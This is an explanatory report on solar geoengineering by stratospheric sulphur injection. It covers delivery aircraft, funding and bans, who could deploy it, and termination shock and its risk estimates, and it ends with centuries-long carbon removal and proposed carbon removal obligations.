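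### The missing aircraft and instruments

Many simulations inject sulphur at about 22 km, but no aircraft can carry a useful load that high. Reflective reports that a purpose-built design could probably reach at least 18–20 km, although the studies lack engineering depth. It cites an estimate that the first such aircraft would take six years and cost $1–1.5 billion to build. A fleet would take longer. Iris Aero, a small American company, expects its proposed IR-1, which nobody has built, to be cheaper and quicker to develop, according to SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought*.

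Existing jets might work at high latitudes, where the stratosphere begins lower. Duffey's team calculated that a converted Boeing 777 freighter could carry 110 tonnes and make 5.7 flights a day. Delivering the 20 million tonnes a year needed for 1°C of cooling at an altitude of 13 km would take about 90 aircraft flying every day of the year, or more if they flew only in the sunnier months. A preliminary engineering study for Reflective also concluded that conversion is feasible, but engineers still have to check risks such as engines going out in the thin air.

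Monitoring would also take years to set up. Reflective calls for near-global measurements of droplet size and distribution, along with ozone, water vapour and stratospheric temperature. New observing systems would take three to eight years to develop, and should then run for three to five years before the large experiment to record normal conditions, making 6–13 years in total. Without those measurements, a government could spend billions on cooling and not know whether the droplets were behaving as planned.

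### Private money, public research and bans

Companies have moved ahead of most governments. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, has raised $75 million, including $60 million in a round announced in October 2025 (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It wants to sell to governments and has hired lobbyists in Washington, but it describes its current work as research and development, not deployment.

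Stardust is developing its own reflective particles instead of using sulphur. New particles might avoid some of sulphur's side effects, but their effects have not been observed after volcanic eruptions, as sulphur's have. Horton and colleagues consider sulphur the only option with a clear path to deployment.

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, already releases SO2 from balloons and sells "Cooling Credits" to pay for it. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company had 13 months of cash left in December 2026. Solar geoengineering would have to continue for decades, so a company that could run out of money in about a year is poorly suited to it.

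Public and philanthropic research has also grown. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million to find out whether cooling methods could ever be feasible, safe and governable. Its programme allows a few small outdoor experiments on questions that researchers cannot answer with models. The Simons Foundation, an American charity, has launched a $50 million fund, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, a briefing from opponents of the technology.

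Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day summit on intervening in the climate, held in Reykjavik in October 2026, where more than 250 people from six continents disagreed deeply about money, governance and deployment. Only two years earlier, Harvard had abandoned SCoPEx, an experiment to study tiny quantities of particles in the stratosphere, after years of controversy over governance and consent.

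Hundreds of researchers support the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign to end public funding and keep the technology from becoming a policy option. In December 2025, African governments met alongside the UN Environment Assembly to begin talks on a similar agreement. The assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither.

Many US state legislatures considered bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes such bans, arguing that responsible research would reveal the technology's faults as well as its benefits. A ban in one state would do little to prevent deployment elsewhere, but it could stop the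 small experiments that might show that SAI is unworkable.

### Who could deploy it?

The low cost has led to fears that a billionaire or small country could cool the planet alone. Horton and colleagues tested this idea against a demanding case, 1°C of cooling by 2050. They do not recommend such a programme, because it would cool the planet by about 0.5°C a decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming.

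A programme would need a fleet of anywhere from under a hundred to several hundred aircraft. Only ten countries have companies that could design and make them: the United States, China, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, India and Brazil. Aerospace companies depend on their governments for contracts and approval, so they would be very unlikely to build such a fleet without official support. The aircraft would also need bases in or near the tropics in both hemispheres.

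A country would then have to keep flying despite opposition from other countries. Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China have enough economic, military and diplomatic power to do this. Either could probably stop a weaker country, but nobody knows whether they could stop each other. This is consistent with a researcher's finding, reported in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature.

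Zarakas and colleagues, by contrast, consider deployment by a single actor plausible. The two views are partly compatible, since that actor could be a superpower. Converted freighters could also let countries that cannot design new aircraft run a smaller, high-latitude programme. The political obstacle would remain, because a fleet that flies daily from known airports for years is easy to find and threaten.

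The Carnegie collection, also from November 2026, has six articles that use public information to infer what governments and industries want. The introduction describes these interests as unsettled but changing quickly, and finds that states and companies increasingly appear to be seeking a strategic advantage. *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics* (Horton, 2026) examines the possibility that a country might also value SAI for prestige. Neither motive would lead a government to choose the programme best for the world's climate.

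### The case for research as insurance

Supporters of research argue that it is needed because the world has not cut emissions fast enough. Joshua Elliott of Renaissance Philanthropy, whose programme organised the Reykjavik summit, told Heatmap News that the world has passed every reasonable threshold at which its current approach could lead to a safe climate. Stardust argues that humanity may eventually need an emergency brake on warming.

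SAI could begin to lower the global temperature within months, faster than any other option. Net carbon removal of 10 billion tonnes a year would take 22 years to cool the planet by 0.1°C. If the climate proved much more sensitive than expected, or ice began to collapse faster, reflecting sunlight might be the only way to cool the planet within a decade. But people can use it in an emergency only if they have already done the research, which would take more than a decade by most of Reflective's estimates.

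Philosophers disagree about whether an emergency would justify using solar geoengineering. Stephen Gardiner has argued that geoengineering could be wrong even if people had to choose between it and a more harmful climate catastrophe. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, replies that people forced into that choice ought to take the less harmful option. Freiman accepts that geoengineering could do unforeseen long-term damage, but argues that this risk alone cannot rule it out because unchecked warming could do the same. This conditional argument does not establish that the world faces such a choice or that SAI would be less harmful.

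Critics dispute the comparison with insurance because policyholders choose to buy cover, while SAI would expose billions of people to side effects they had not agreed to. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, argues that deployment would create winners and losers and undermine people's rights. Supporters can reply that warming also harms people who never agreed to it, often those who emitted least. That is a good reason to study SAI, but it does not settle who should decide whether to use it.

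### Would it weaken emission cuts?

Zarakas and colleagues warn that SAI could become an excuse to delay cutting emissions. People often call this moral hazard, a term from insurance for taking less care because someone else will cover the loss. The economist Gernot Wagner argues in *Geoengineering* that people usually misuse the term, and that some of the added risk-taking can be rational, as when a driver wearing a seat belt drives a little faster.

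The comparison fails if someone other than the driver gets hurt. Ten more years of emissions at the current rate would add about 0.2°C of warming. By the rough calculation above, masking that warming would take about 1.4 million tonnes of SO2 every year, and the people doing the work would mostly be descendants of those who caused the delay. If they stopped suddenly, the masked warming would return quickly.

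Freiman considers it plausible that research would exaggerate the benefits of geoengineering and weaken support for other policies, but notes that advocates of every climate policy have the same incentive to exaggerate. Widespread distrust of geoengineering might limit the loss of support. Some researchers instead expect countries that fear another country's unilateral cooling programme to cut their own emissions to make it less likely.

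The theoretical evidence is mixed. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* reports a few game-theory studies in which the prospect of solar geoengineering could make a climate agreement easier to reach, though possibly with smaller emission cuts. These models are abstract, and no government has yet had a working cooling programme to rely on. The worry is still reasonable, because politicians benefit from postponing costs and SAI would give them a new way to do so.

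### Could it cause conflict?

Governments might disagree about how much to cool the planet. Russia might prefer a warmer climate than India, and either could blame a drought or flood on solar geoengineering. Because scientists could rarely prove or disprove the accusation, even a programme that benefited most countries could create lasting disputes.

A country that objected could try counter-geoengineering, for example by releasing a gas that warms the planet. The threat might deter others from acting alone, but *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* warns that it could also lead to brinkmanship. Horton and colleagues warn that a dispute between the United States and China could be very dangerous. They recommend that policymakers promote talks between the two countries and consider how to give poorer countries a meaningful role in later decisions.

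Critics see the growth in private funding as a reason to doubt that poorer countries would have much influence. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026) says solar geoengineering has entered mainstream politics largely because of this money, and asks whose interests it serves. Some supporters of research share part of the concern. Talati's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025) calls for inclusive and accountable oversight as investment grows.

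No international body has clear authority to approve a cooling programme, set its temperature target or order it to stop. Oversight would be easier to establish while experiments involve 10 tonnes of SO2 than after countries have built fleets. Planning has begun in Europe, where the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers policymakers four scenarios for 2036 for testing possible rules.

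## What happens if solar geoengineering stops?

If a solar geoengineering programme that was masking a lot of warming stopped suddenly and nobody restarted it, at least half of the masked warming would probably return within ten years. Scientists call this rapid warming termination shock. Its severity depends mainly on how much warming the programme was masking, and its likelihood depends on whether anyone would still be able and willing to restart it.

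### Why the cooling would have to continue for so long

Sulphur droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but much of the CO2 whose warming they offset stays in the air for centuries. People would therefore have to keep injecting sulphur until carbon removal had lowered CO2 enough to make the cooling unnecessary. The warming to be masked keeps growing until emissions reach net zero, and it shrinks substantially only once removals exceed emissions.

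Suppose warming would otherwise peak at 2.6°C, UNEP's projection for 2100 if countries keep their pledges, and people used SAI to hold it at 1.5°C. To stop SAI without temperatures rising again, they would have to remove about 2,400 billion tonnes of CO2. At a net 10 billion tonnes a year, that would take about 240 years, on top of the decades needed to reach net zero.

Baur, Nauels and colleagues (2023), in *The deployment length of solar radiation modification*, examined a much wider range of cases. They took 355 emission scenarios that match countries' pledges for 2030 and extended them to 2500, with net removal eventually levelling off at between zero and 40 billion tonnes a year. They ran each scenario through 600 versions of a simple climate model to calculate how long solar geoengineering would have to continue to keep warming at 1.5°C.

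About 5% of the 213,000 runs needed no solar geoengineering, and 15% needed it for more than 470 years, the longest period the study could measure. In scenarios that reach about 2.4°C by 2100, the level then expected from countries' pledges, every run needed it for at least a century, and most needed it for 150–300 years. Even when warming would otherwise have peaked at around 1.8°C, the middle half of runs needed it for 96–195 years. On these results, a modest programme would last for several generations, although supporters often describe one as "peak shaving", a temporary measure to lower the peak of an overshoot.

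Nobody could know in advance how long a solar geoengineering programme would last, because that depends on future emissions, the growth of carbon removal and how strongly the climate responds to both. Baur and colleagues found that none of these factors alone could guarantee a short programme. Their estimates of its length may also be too low, because they set no limit on total CO2 storage. They reasoned that there is probably room for at least 8,000 billion tonnes underground, which is more than five times the prudent limit of 1,460 billion tonnes that Gidden and colleagues calculated.

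A programme could end sooner if people accepted some of the warming it had been masking. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) therefore reject the common claim that solar geoengineering can never stop once it has started. They calculate that phasing it out over 50 years for each degree of warming masked would limit the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade. But a gradual phase-out still requires people who can keep the aircraft flying until it is complete.

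### How fast the warming would return

About 92% of the droplets would remain a month after the last flight, and it would take more than eight months for half of them to disappear. The ocean would slow the warming further. Parker and Irvine cite simulations in which about a quarter of the eventual warming from a sudden change in the planet's heat balance appears within a year, half within ten years and three-quarters within a century. If flights resumed within a few months, the temperature would hardly have changed.

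The masked warming could return faster than these fractions suggest, because they are fractions of the warming that would follow after many centuries, which is more than SAI would be masking when it stopped. *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which all the masked warming returns in five to eight years.

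The next table uses both estimates to compare a modest programme with a large one. The removal figures assume the usual 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes.

| | Masking 0.5°C | Masking 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Extra warming in the ten years after a sudden stop | 0.25–0.5°C | 1–2°C |
| Compared with today's rate of warming | 1–2 times | 4–7 times |
| Time for a gradual phase-out | 25 years | 100 years |
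| Net removal needed to end it without warming | 1,100 billion tonnes | 4,400 billion tonnes |
| Time at a net 10 billion tonnes a year | 110 years | 440 years |

The extra warming would add to any warming from continuing emissions. In the 0.5°C case, the world would warm for a decade at perhaps two or three times today's rate. That would be harmful, but many societies could probably cope. This case is close to the smallest that counts as a termination shock. Parker and Irvine suggest that the danger begins when a programme masks a few tenths of a degree, and cite a proposed threshold of 0.4°C.

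In the 2°C case, about half a degree of warming could return in the first two or three years, leaving little time for farmers to change crops or for planners to build defences. Ending the programme safely would also be much harder, because it would require removing three times as much carbon dioxide as the prudent limit for underground storage.

Simulations have produced warming of about 2°C per decade after solar geoengineering stops suddenly and permanently. This often-quoted figure comes from studies of a severe case, in which the geoengineering had been masking many decades of high emissions. Stopping a smaller programme would cause less warming.

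Such rapid change would be especially hard on wildlife. SRM360's *What is termination shock?* cites a study in which species would have to move almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate.

Stopping carbon removal would have a milder effect than stopping solar geoengineering. Tanaka, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention*, compared the two using a simple climate model. They gave both the same effect on the planet's heat balance from 2040, then phased each out over five years. The cooling from solar geoengineering disappeared completely. The cooling from carbon removal faded more slowly, and part of it remained because the carbon already removed stayed in storage. The model assumed that none of this carbon leaked.

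### The double catastrophe

As long as countries could continue a large programme, they would have a strong reason to do so. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, therefore looked for an event that could stop it against everyone's wishes. Their scenario has four steps:

1. Warming continues, and extreme weather or the threat of an ice-sheet collapse persuades countries to begin SAI.
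2. The temperature stabilises, but emissions stay high, so the amount of masked warming grows each year.
3. A nuclear war, pandemic or other global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity and ends society's ability to continue the flights.
4. The droplets fall out, and the survivors face warming of perhaps 2°C per decade.

If many countries could run the programme, the third step would require an extraordinary disaster. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 flu would have been enough, because both left major industrial countries with their technical capacity intact. If one small country ran the programme alone, a local disaster could stop it, but other countries could take over and then phase it out slowly.

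The fourth step matters because the survivors would depend on local farming. Without fertiliser and fuel from elsewhere, their harvests would already be smaller. A few days of extreme heat while crops are flowering or setting seed can ruin a harvest. Communities could store food in good years, but as the climate changed they might not know which crops to plant or have the right seeds. The forecasting centres that could have advised them would probably be gone.

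After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet, at first adding to the cooling from SAI. As the smoke and the SAI droplets cleared, survivors would go from severe cold to rapid warming.

Baum and colleagues think the survivors might adapt and rebuild, but they cannot rule out human extinction. They call this part of their paper exploratory and say almost nothing is understood about how a society would cope with rapid warming after a collapse. The scenario shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

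### When would SAI reduce the risk?

Baum and colleagues propose a rule for deciding whether to use SAI. It considers only the risk of permanently destroying advanced civilisation, which includes extinction, because they think a loss of that size outweighs all others. In simplified notation, SAI reduces this risk if the following value is positive:

*V* ≈ *p*₁*q*₁ − *p*₂*q*₂

- *p*₁ is the chance that the world has climate change but no other global catastrophe.
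- *q*₁ is the chance that climate change then permanently destroys civilisation.
- *p*₂ is the chance of a catastrophe that would stop SAI but that civilisation could otherwise survive.
- *q*₂ is the chance that this catastrophe and the sudden warming together destroy civilisation permanently.

As an invented example, suppose that *p*₁*q*₁ is 0.5% and *p*₂ is 10%. If *q*₂ is 2%, *p*₂*q*₂ is 0.2%, and SAI reduces the overall risk. If *q*₂ is 10%, *p*₂*q*₂ is 1%, and SAI increases it. The rule cannot yet settle the question because nobody knows *q*₂ to within a factor of five.

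Baum and colleagues think it plausible that climate change alone would be unlikely to destroy civilisation. In that case, following their rule could mean enduring great harm from warming to avoid a small risk of something worse. They add that it might be better not to develop SAI at all if future leaders would be tempted to use it anyway.

That conclusion depends on a simplified rule, which assumes that successful SAI carries almost no risk of its own, that a halt without a wider catastrophe is very unlikely, and that SAI does not affect the chance of a catastrophe. But SAI could lower that chance by preventing famines and mass migration, or raise it by causing a conflict over the world's temperature. The rule also counts only permanent destruction, so it gives no weight to the many people whom cooling might save from extreme heat. Someone who counts those lives could accept a small increase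 in the risk of permanent destruction.

### Parker and Irvine: a lasting halt is unlikely

Parker and Irvine argue that most writing on termination shock describes how bad it would be and neglects how likely it is. A shock would occur only if the programme were masking substantial warming, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months or longer. Because it would have to stay off that long, any capable country that kept spare aircraft would have time to restart it before the temperature rose much.

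A physical attack would have to disable most of a fleet of hundreds of aircraft spread over many airfields, as well as the backups. A cyberattack might disable a whole system at once, but engineers would still have months to repair it.

Cost would rarely prevent a restart. Parker and Irvine assume that rebuilding the fleet would cost $50 billion, with running costs of $12.5 billion a year. World output would have to fall by more than 90% before a restart cost the 20 largest economies more than 1% of their remaining output. China or the United States could pay for it alone with less than 1% of its output, even after losing 70% of its economy. By comparison, the First World War and the 1918 flu together reduced Europe's output by 13%, and the Second World War by 21%.

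Parker and Irvine also doubt that governments would choose to stop suddenly. Even a government that opposed the programme would probably want to phase it out gradually, just as someone who opposed building a nuclear power station would still want it shut down safely. A government that did want an immediate halt would have to impose it on every other country able to fly the aircraft. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that poor countries harmed by the programme might therefore be unable to end it.

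They concede that a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or an unprecedented pandemic could cause a double catastrophe by ending SAI everywhere, and that few policies could prevent this. They reply that the same disaster would also disrupt farming and medicine, on which billions of people depend. That is true, but losing SAI would add rapid warming just as survivors were trying to grow food without modern supplies.

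Parker and Irvine also say that a resilient system could be built, but governments might not build one. They cite the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident as cases where people failed to take adequate precautions.

### Tang and Kemp: some disasters would disable the backups too

Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, describe termination shock as a latent risk that stays dormant in normal times and appears when society is already weakened. SAI would make the likely effects of climate change milder but some unlikely outcomes much worse. Tang and Kemp focus on disasters that could disable the main fleet and the backups at the same time.

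A solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859 could interrupt solar geoengineering by damaging power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics around the world, with perhaps less than a day's warning. Power failures could last for months or years. Spare aircraft would be of little use without working navigation, fuel supplies and airfields. A nuclear war could cause similar electrical damage through electromagnetic pulses and also destroy airfields. A severe pandemic might leave too few people to operate the equipment.

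Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would respond sensibly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an extra three billion vaccine doses would have cost $18–120 billion and brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion, yet production remained too low. After a larger disaster, governments would have to restore power, food and hospitals, and might neglect a threat that would take months to appear.

Because a programme could last for centuries, even a small yearly risk matters. Tang and Kemp cite a model estimate of a 0.9% chance per year of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which would add up to an 84% chance over 200 years. For an extreme solar storm, the estimates they cite range from 0.46% to 20.3% per decade, which implies 9% to 99% over 200 years. These calculations are weak evidence about the distant future, and a nuclear war or solar storm would not necessarily stop SAI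 for long. But nobody can safely assume that such a long period will pass without a global catastrophe.

### Where the two sides disagree

The two pairs of researchers agree on most of the physics. Both accept that a small programme carries little risk and that a local disaster would not cause a lasting halt. Tang and Kemp also accept that only a global calamity could cause a severe shock, and only if SAI was masking a lot of warming. The pairs disagree about how large a programme people would choose and how they would respond to a disaster.

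Tang and Kemp expect countries to turn to SAI in an emergency, after emission cuts have failed. Countries would then be masking a lot of warming while cooperating poorly. Parker and Irvine describe how a well-designed programme could work. The record on emissions gives some support to Tang and Kemp's more pessimistic view, but it does not show how countries would behave once a halt to SAI threatened them directly.

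The vaccine comparison is weaker than it seems, because supplying the whole world with vaccines required cooperation, whereas one capable country could restart SAI for its own benefit. During the pandemic, rich countries put their own populations first, and the same self-interest would give such a country reason to restart.

The small number of capable countries is a more serious problem for Parker and Irvine's argument. Horton and colleagues found that only ten countries have companies that could design and build the aircraft. Six of those ten have nuclear weapons, and three others, Germany, Japan and Canada, are allies of the United States. A large nuclear war could therefore devastate nearly all of them, with Brazil the most likely exception. Other countries could keep spare aircraft, but they would have to buy them and train crews beforehand.

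On balance, Parker and Irvine are probably right about terrorism, recessions and regional wars, while Tang and Kemp are right that backups offer much less protection against a global catastrophe. Even then, a collapse would have to last long enough for the masked warming to return. Both sides recommend masking only a small amount of warming, which would reduce the damage from a sudden stop whoever is right about human behaviour.

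### What economic models find

Two economic studies from 2026 include the risk of a sudden halt and reach different conclusions. Estrada and colleagues argue that if climate policy fails, societies could pass a social tipping point and begin to accept risks they would once have rejected, including solar geoengineering. Suddenly stopping it could then push parts of the climate past physical tipping points.

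Their model does not simulate the politics. It assumes a fixed chance of failure each year, *p*, so the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A 1% yearly risk of failure adds up to 63% over a century, and a 0.1% yearly risk adds up to about 10%. After a failure, solar geoengineering never resumes. The chance of catastrophic economic damage depends on how fast the planet warms, and reaches 50% at 1.2°C per decade. A catastrophe at 3°C of warming costs a quarter of world output.

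If countries never cut emissions and the masked warming returns quickly after a failure, solar geoengineering reduces expected damage only when the yearly risk of failure is below about 0.5%. If the warming takes 20 years to return, the risk can be as high as 4.5%. Expected losses are greatest at a yearly risk of about 3%, because a less reliable programme would probably fail early, before it was masking much warming, and a more reliable one might never fail.

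Estrada and colleagues also tested fixed amounts of cooling. They used yearly risks from 0 to 10% and had the warming return over periods of 1 to 20 years. The table gives the share of combinations in which solar geoengineering increased expected damage.

| Warming masked | Strong emission cuts from 2030 | No emission cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3°C | 9.7% | 25.7% |
| 2°C | 59.4% | 95.9% |

These shares depend on the ranges the researchers chose, so they are not probabilities. They do support the view that large programmes are much riskier than small ones, especially without emission cuts. Estrada and colleagues see a paradox, because the countries most likely to need solar geoengineering would be those that had failed to cooperate on emissions, yet running it safely requires even more cooperation.

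Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, reach a more favourable result. They assume that the programme has a 0.5% risk of stopping each year, that it never restarts, and that stopping permanently lowers productivity, by as much as 12.5% if CO2 is at 800 ppm at the time. People are still better off with geoengineering in their main case and under many other assumptions. In their model, a breakthrough in clean energy or carbon removal often arrives before the programme begins. When the programme does begin, it prevents decades of damage before the masked warming becomes large.

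The two results conflict less than they seem to. A 0.5% yearly risk of a halt is close to the break-even point that Estrada and colleagues find even for a poorly managed programme. Hartzmark and Shue find that geoengineering can leave people worse off if the risk of a halt is very high and the losses are large at moderate CO2 levels. Whether geoengineering leaves people better or worse off therefore depends on the yearly risk and the damage from rapid warming, and there is little evidence about either. Both studies also assume that a halt is permanent, which Parker and Irvine dispute.

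Hartzmark and Shue call the warming masked by solar geoengineering an "ecological debt" that only carbon removal can repay. Even a breakthrough in removal might not make it safe to stop, because only a limited amount of CO2 could be removed each year, and cheap removal would lower the carbon price, which encourages new emissions. Solar geoengineering could also delay the breakthrough by making better removal methods less rewarding to invent. In their main case, a programme discourages research on carbon removal until CO2 reaches 706 ppm. Above that level it encourages research, because the danger of a halt makes removal more valuable. By their formula, 706 ppm of CO2 would cause about 3.1°C of warming if the programme stopped.

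## Can institutions keep removing carbon for centuries?

Societies have kept some public tasks going for centuries, but most of these protected the people who paid for them. Reversing climate change would mainly benefit other countries and later generations, and no government has yet committed to it for centuries.

The argument that reversal depends on a stable, organised society has four premises:

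1. **The work is large.** Undoing even a few tenths of a degree takes hundreds of billions of tonnes of net removal.
2. **It lasts longer than any government.** Even at a net 10 billion tonnes a year, cooling the planet by 0.3°C takes 67 years.
3. **It pays those who do it little.** Most of the benefit of each tonne goes to people in other countries or people not yet born.
4. **Many states have to share the cost.** No country is likely to pay for everyone, and any country that keeps emitting cancels some of the others' work.

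If all four hold, reversal takes technology and a society that can raise money, enforce agreements and train engineers for generations. How many generations depends on which damage people want to stop.

### How long would it take to stop the sea rising?

Some damage, such as sea-level rise and the release of carbon from thawing permafrost, keeps growing long after the temperature stops rising. *Stabilizing time-lagged climate impacts requires net-negative emissions for centuries* (Bednar, Baklanov and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long people would have to remove carbon to halt these two impacts.

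Peak temperature determines how far each climate impact has already progressed and how fast it is advancing, and carbon removal gradually slows that advance. The rate of removal therefore matters as well as the total. Two programmes that remove the same amount would bring the temperature down to about the same level, but the sea would rise further under the slower one.

The researchers built four scenarios:

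- **Full portfolio.** All the technologies that climate models usually include are available.
- **Slow emission cuts.** Emissions fall more slowly in the near term.
- **Limited removal.** CO2 storage grows slowly, and there is a cap on bioenergy with carbon capture and direct air capture.
- **Multiple failures.** Emissions fall slowly and removal is limited too.

For each scenario, the researchers combined many emission pathways with a wide range of possible physical responses and recorded the earliest date at which both impacts stopped growing. In all four scenarios, net-negative emissions have to continue far beyond the 23rd century. The University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute, where some of the researchers work, describes the result more cautiously as at least 250 years. The stopping dates within each scenario span at least two centuries, so the evidence that net-negative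 emissions must last for centuries is much stronger than the evidence for any particular date.

The table compares the best and worst cases. The row on total removal is a rough calculation from the usual warming per tonne.

| | Full portfolio | Multiple failures |
|---|---|---|
| Peak warming (median) | about 1.7°C | about 2.5°C |
| Net removal a year | about 18 billion tonnes | about 9 billion tonnes |
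| Warming when both impacts stop growing | slightly below 0.5°C | slightly below 1.5°C |
| Net removal for that much cooling | about 2,700 billion tonnes | about 2,200 billion tonnes |
| Permafrost emissions as a share of net removal, in extreme runs | below 15% | above 30% |

In the best case, people have to cool the planet by almost 1°C from today's temperature. In the worst case, they stop at a higher temperature, but only after much more damage. Sea level rises by more than four metres in 4.4% of the multiple-failure results. The other two scenarios end just below 1°C, which suggests that faster removal can partly make up for slow emission cuts, and faster cuts can partly make up for slow removal.

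All four scenarios, even the worst, make the fairly optimistic assumption that emissions will soon peak and renewable energy will keep expanding rapidly. The best case also removes almost twice as much CO2 as the prudent limit for underground storage. Bednar and colleagues call the scenarios exploratory and increasingly speculative the further they extend.

In *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by looking for the best economic policy. They linked DICE, a simple model of the world economy, to a climate model with 600 equally likely versions of how the planet might respond to emissions. They looked for the single policy that does best on average across all 600, because governments have to act before they know which version is true. Economists usually find the best policy for each version separately, as if governments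 already knew.

That policy reaches net zero in 2041, about two decades earlier than the median of the separate policies. Warming peaks at 1.5°C. People then remove a large, steady amount of CO2 for two centuries, until the temperature is back at its pre-industrial level. Damage grows faster than temperature, so the extra effort is worthwhile as insurance against the worst versions, even though some of the spending will have been unnecessary if the planet responds mildly. When the researchers replaced the economic damage estimates with a fixed temperature limit, the best policy still included long-term removal, as a precaution against versions in which warming peaks late.

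Three researchers worked on both studies, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Gasser and colleagues also assume that scientists never learn which version is true. Scientists would surely learn something over two centuries, so the result is better read as a plan that later generations could revise. The model's schedule starts in 2015, and the world is already behind it.

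### How well do the premises hold?

At $200 a tonne, removing 18 billion tonnes a year would cost about 3% of present world output. Johannes Bednar, who led the first study, told the Environmental Change Institute that getting started is the hardest part and that the work should become easier as removal takes up a shrinking share of the economy. If world output grew by 1% a year, it would be about seven times as large after 200 years, and the same removal would cost only 0.4% of it. But this reply assumes two centuries of growth, which already requires much of the stability that is necessary according to the argument.

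The premise about time is the strongest. The US constitution, often called the oldest written national constitution still in force, took effect 237 years ago. A 250-year removal programme would have to outlast most of the political systems that started it.

Unlike solar geoengineering, however, carbon removal would not have to run continuously. If removal stopped for 50 years, emissions stayed at net zero and the storage did not leak, the temperature would probably change little. The sea would rise by perhaps another 20 centimetres, based on Schleussner and colleagues' estimate for time spent above 1.5°C. A society could therefore lose decades to a war or a depression and still finish the work, if it kept or relearned the skills.

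Removing carbon doesn't pay for a country acting alone, even when the world as a whole benefits. Suppose that removing a tonne costs $200 and prevents $400 of damage worldwide. A country that would have suffered 2% of that damage spends $200 to save itself $8. A company, however, will remove carbon for as long as someone pays it enough. The owners and workers of a large removal industry would also have a strong reason to lobby for its survival.

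IIASA, the Austrian research institute where both studies originated, argues that countries growing richer and more exposed to rising seas have strong incentives to adopt ambitious removal targets. These countries do have a strong reason to want the world to act, but a weaker reason to pay for removal themselves, because the sea along their coasts would rise just as slowly if other countries did it.

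Spending on carbon removal might become harder to justify as it succeeded. Once warming had fallen back to 1.5°C, heatwaves would have eased, but voters would have to keep paying for net removal for generations to halt sea-level rise, which most of them could barely notice.

A few large economies could carry more of the cost than the last premise suggests. The United States, China and the European Union produce about 60% of world output. If they alone paid to remove 10 billion tonnes a year at $200 a tonne, they would spend about 2.8% of their combined output. But they could not achieve net-negative emissions if everyone else kept emitting heavily, and much of the suitable storage lies in other countries. So reversal needs broad cooperation on cutting emissions and on storage, even if only a few countries pay for removal.

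### Making emitters owe the removal

Novel carbon removal now depends mostly on voluntary purchases by one company. Gasser and colleagues conclude that under ordinary carbon pricing, long-term removal would require "unrealistic levels of public subsidies". They call for new financial arrangements and global institutions that "should last centuries".

Bednar, Obersteiner and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing the net negative carbon economy*, proposed one such arrangement, the carbon removal obligation. It treats emissions beyond the carbon budget as a debt that the emitter has to repay in tonnes:

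1. Governments choose a temperature limit and work out how much CO2 people can still emit within it.
2. Once that budget has run out, a company that emits a tonne takes on an obligation to remove a tonne by a set date.
3. Until then, the company pays interest on the obligation. A central bank sets the basic rate, and a commercial bank adds more for companies that seem likely to fail.
4. By the due date, the company removes the tonne itself or pays someone else to do it, and the obligation ends.

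Unless companies are charged interest on the removals they owe, they can save money by delaying them. If a company can postpone a $200 removal for 40 years and earn 4% a year on its money in the meantime, it has to set aside only about $42 today. Paying 4% interest on the obligation, or $8 a year, would add about $158 in today's money, bringing the total to $200, the same as removing the tonne at once. The company would then have no financial reason to wait, and more reason to cut emissions.

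The researchers tested the effect of interest on carbon debt in models of 1.5°C pathways. In the cases where interest reduced the total debt by at least 30%, the median debt fell from about 11 years of global emissions to about 7. The yearly cost of cutting emissions and removing carbon peaked at 2.4% of world output instead of 4.5%. But costs were higher in the early decades, and the total cost in today's money rose from 1.6% to 2.0% of output.

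If a company goes bankrupt, the bank that issued its obligation has to arrange the removal. In *Beyond emissions trading to a negative carbon economy* (2023), Bednar, Macinante and colleagues revised the design so that nobody can write the debt off. They also applied it to all emissions after the carbon budget runs out, not just those that exceed current removal. This shortens the obligations considerably, because companies can start meeting them before the world reaches net-negative emissions. Shorter obligations are safer because a company is less likely to fail within 15 years than within 60.

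Even so, future governments might not enforce the debt. The 2021 paper lists several ways the system could fail. Companies might emit freely because they expect governments to relax the targets. Companies closest to bankruptcy would have the most to gain from borrowing, and indebted companies would have a reason to lobby for their debts to be cancelled. The public might end up bailing them out.

The greatest danger is probably that removal will cost much more than expected. Debtors and the banks backing them would then all be in financial trouble at the same time. A government would have to choose between letting its banks fail and forgiving the debt, and a parliament could repeal any law against forgiving it.

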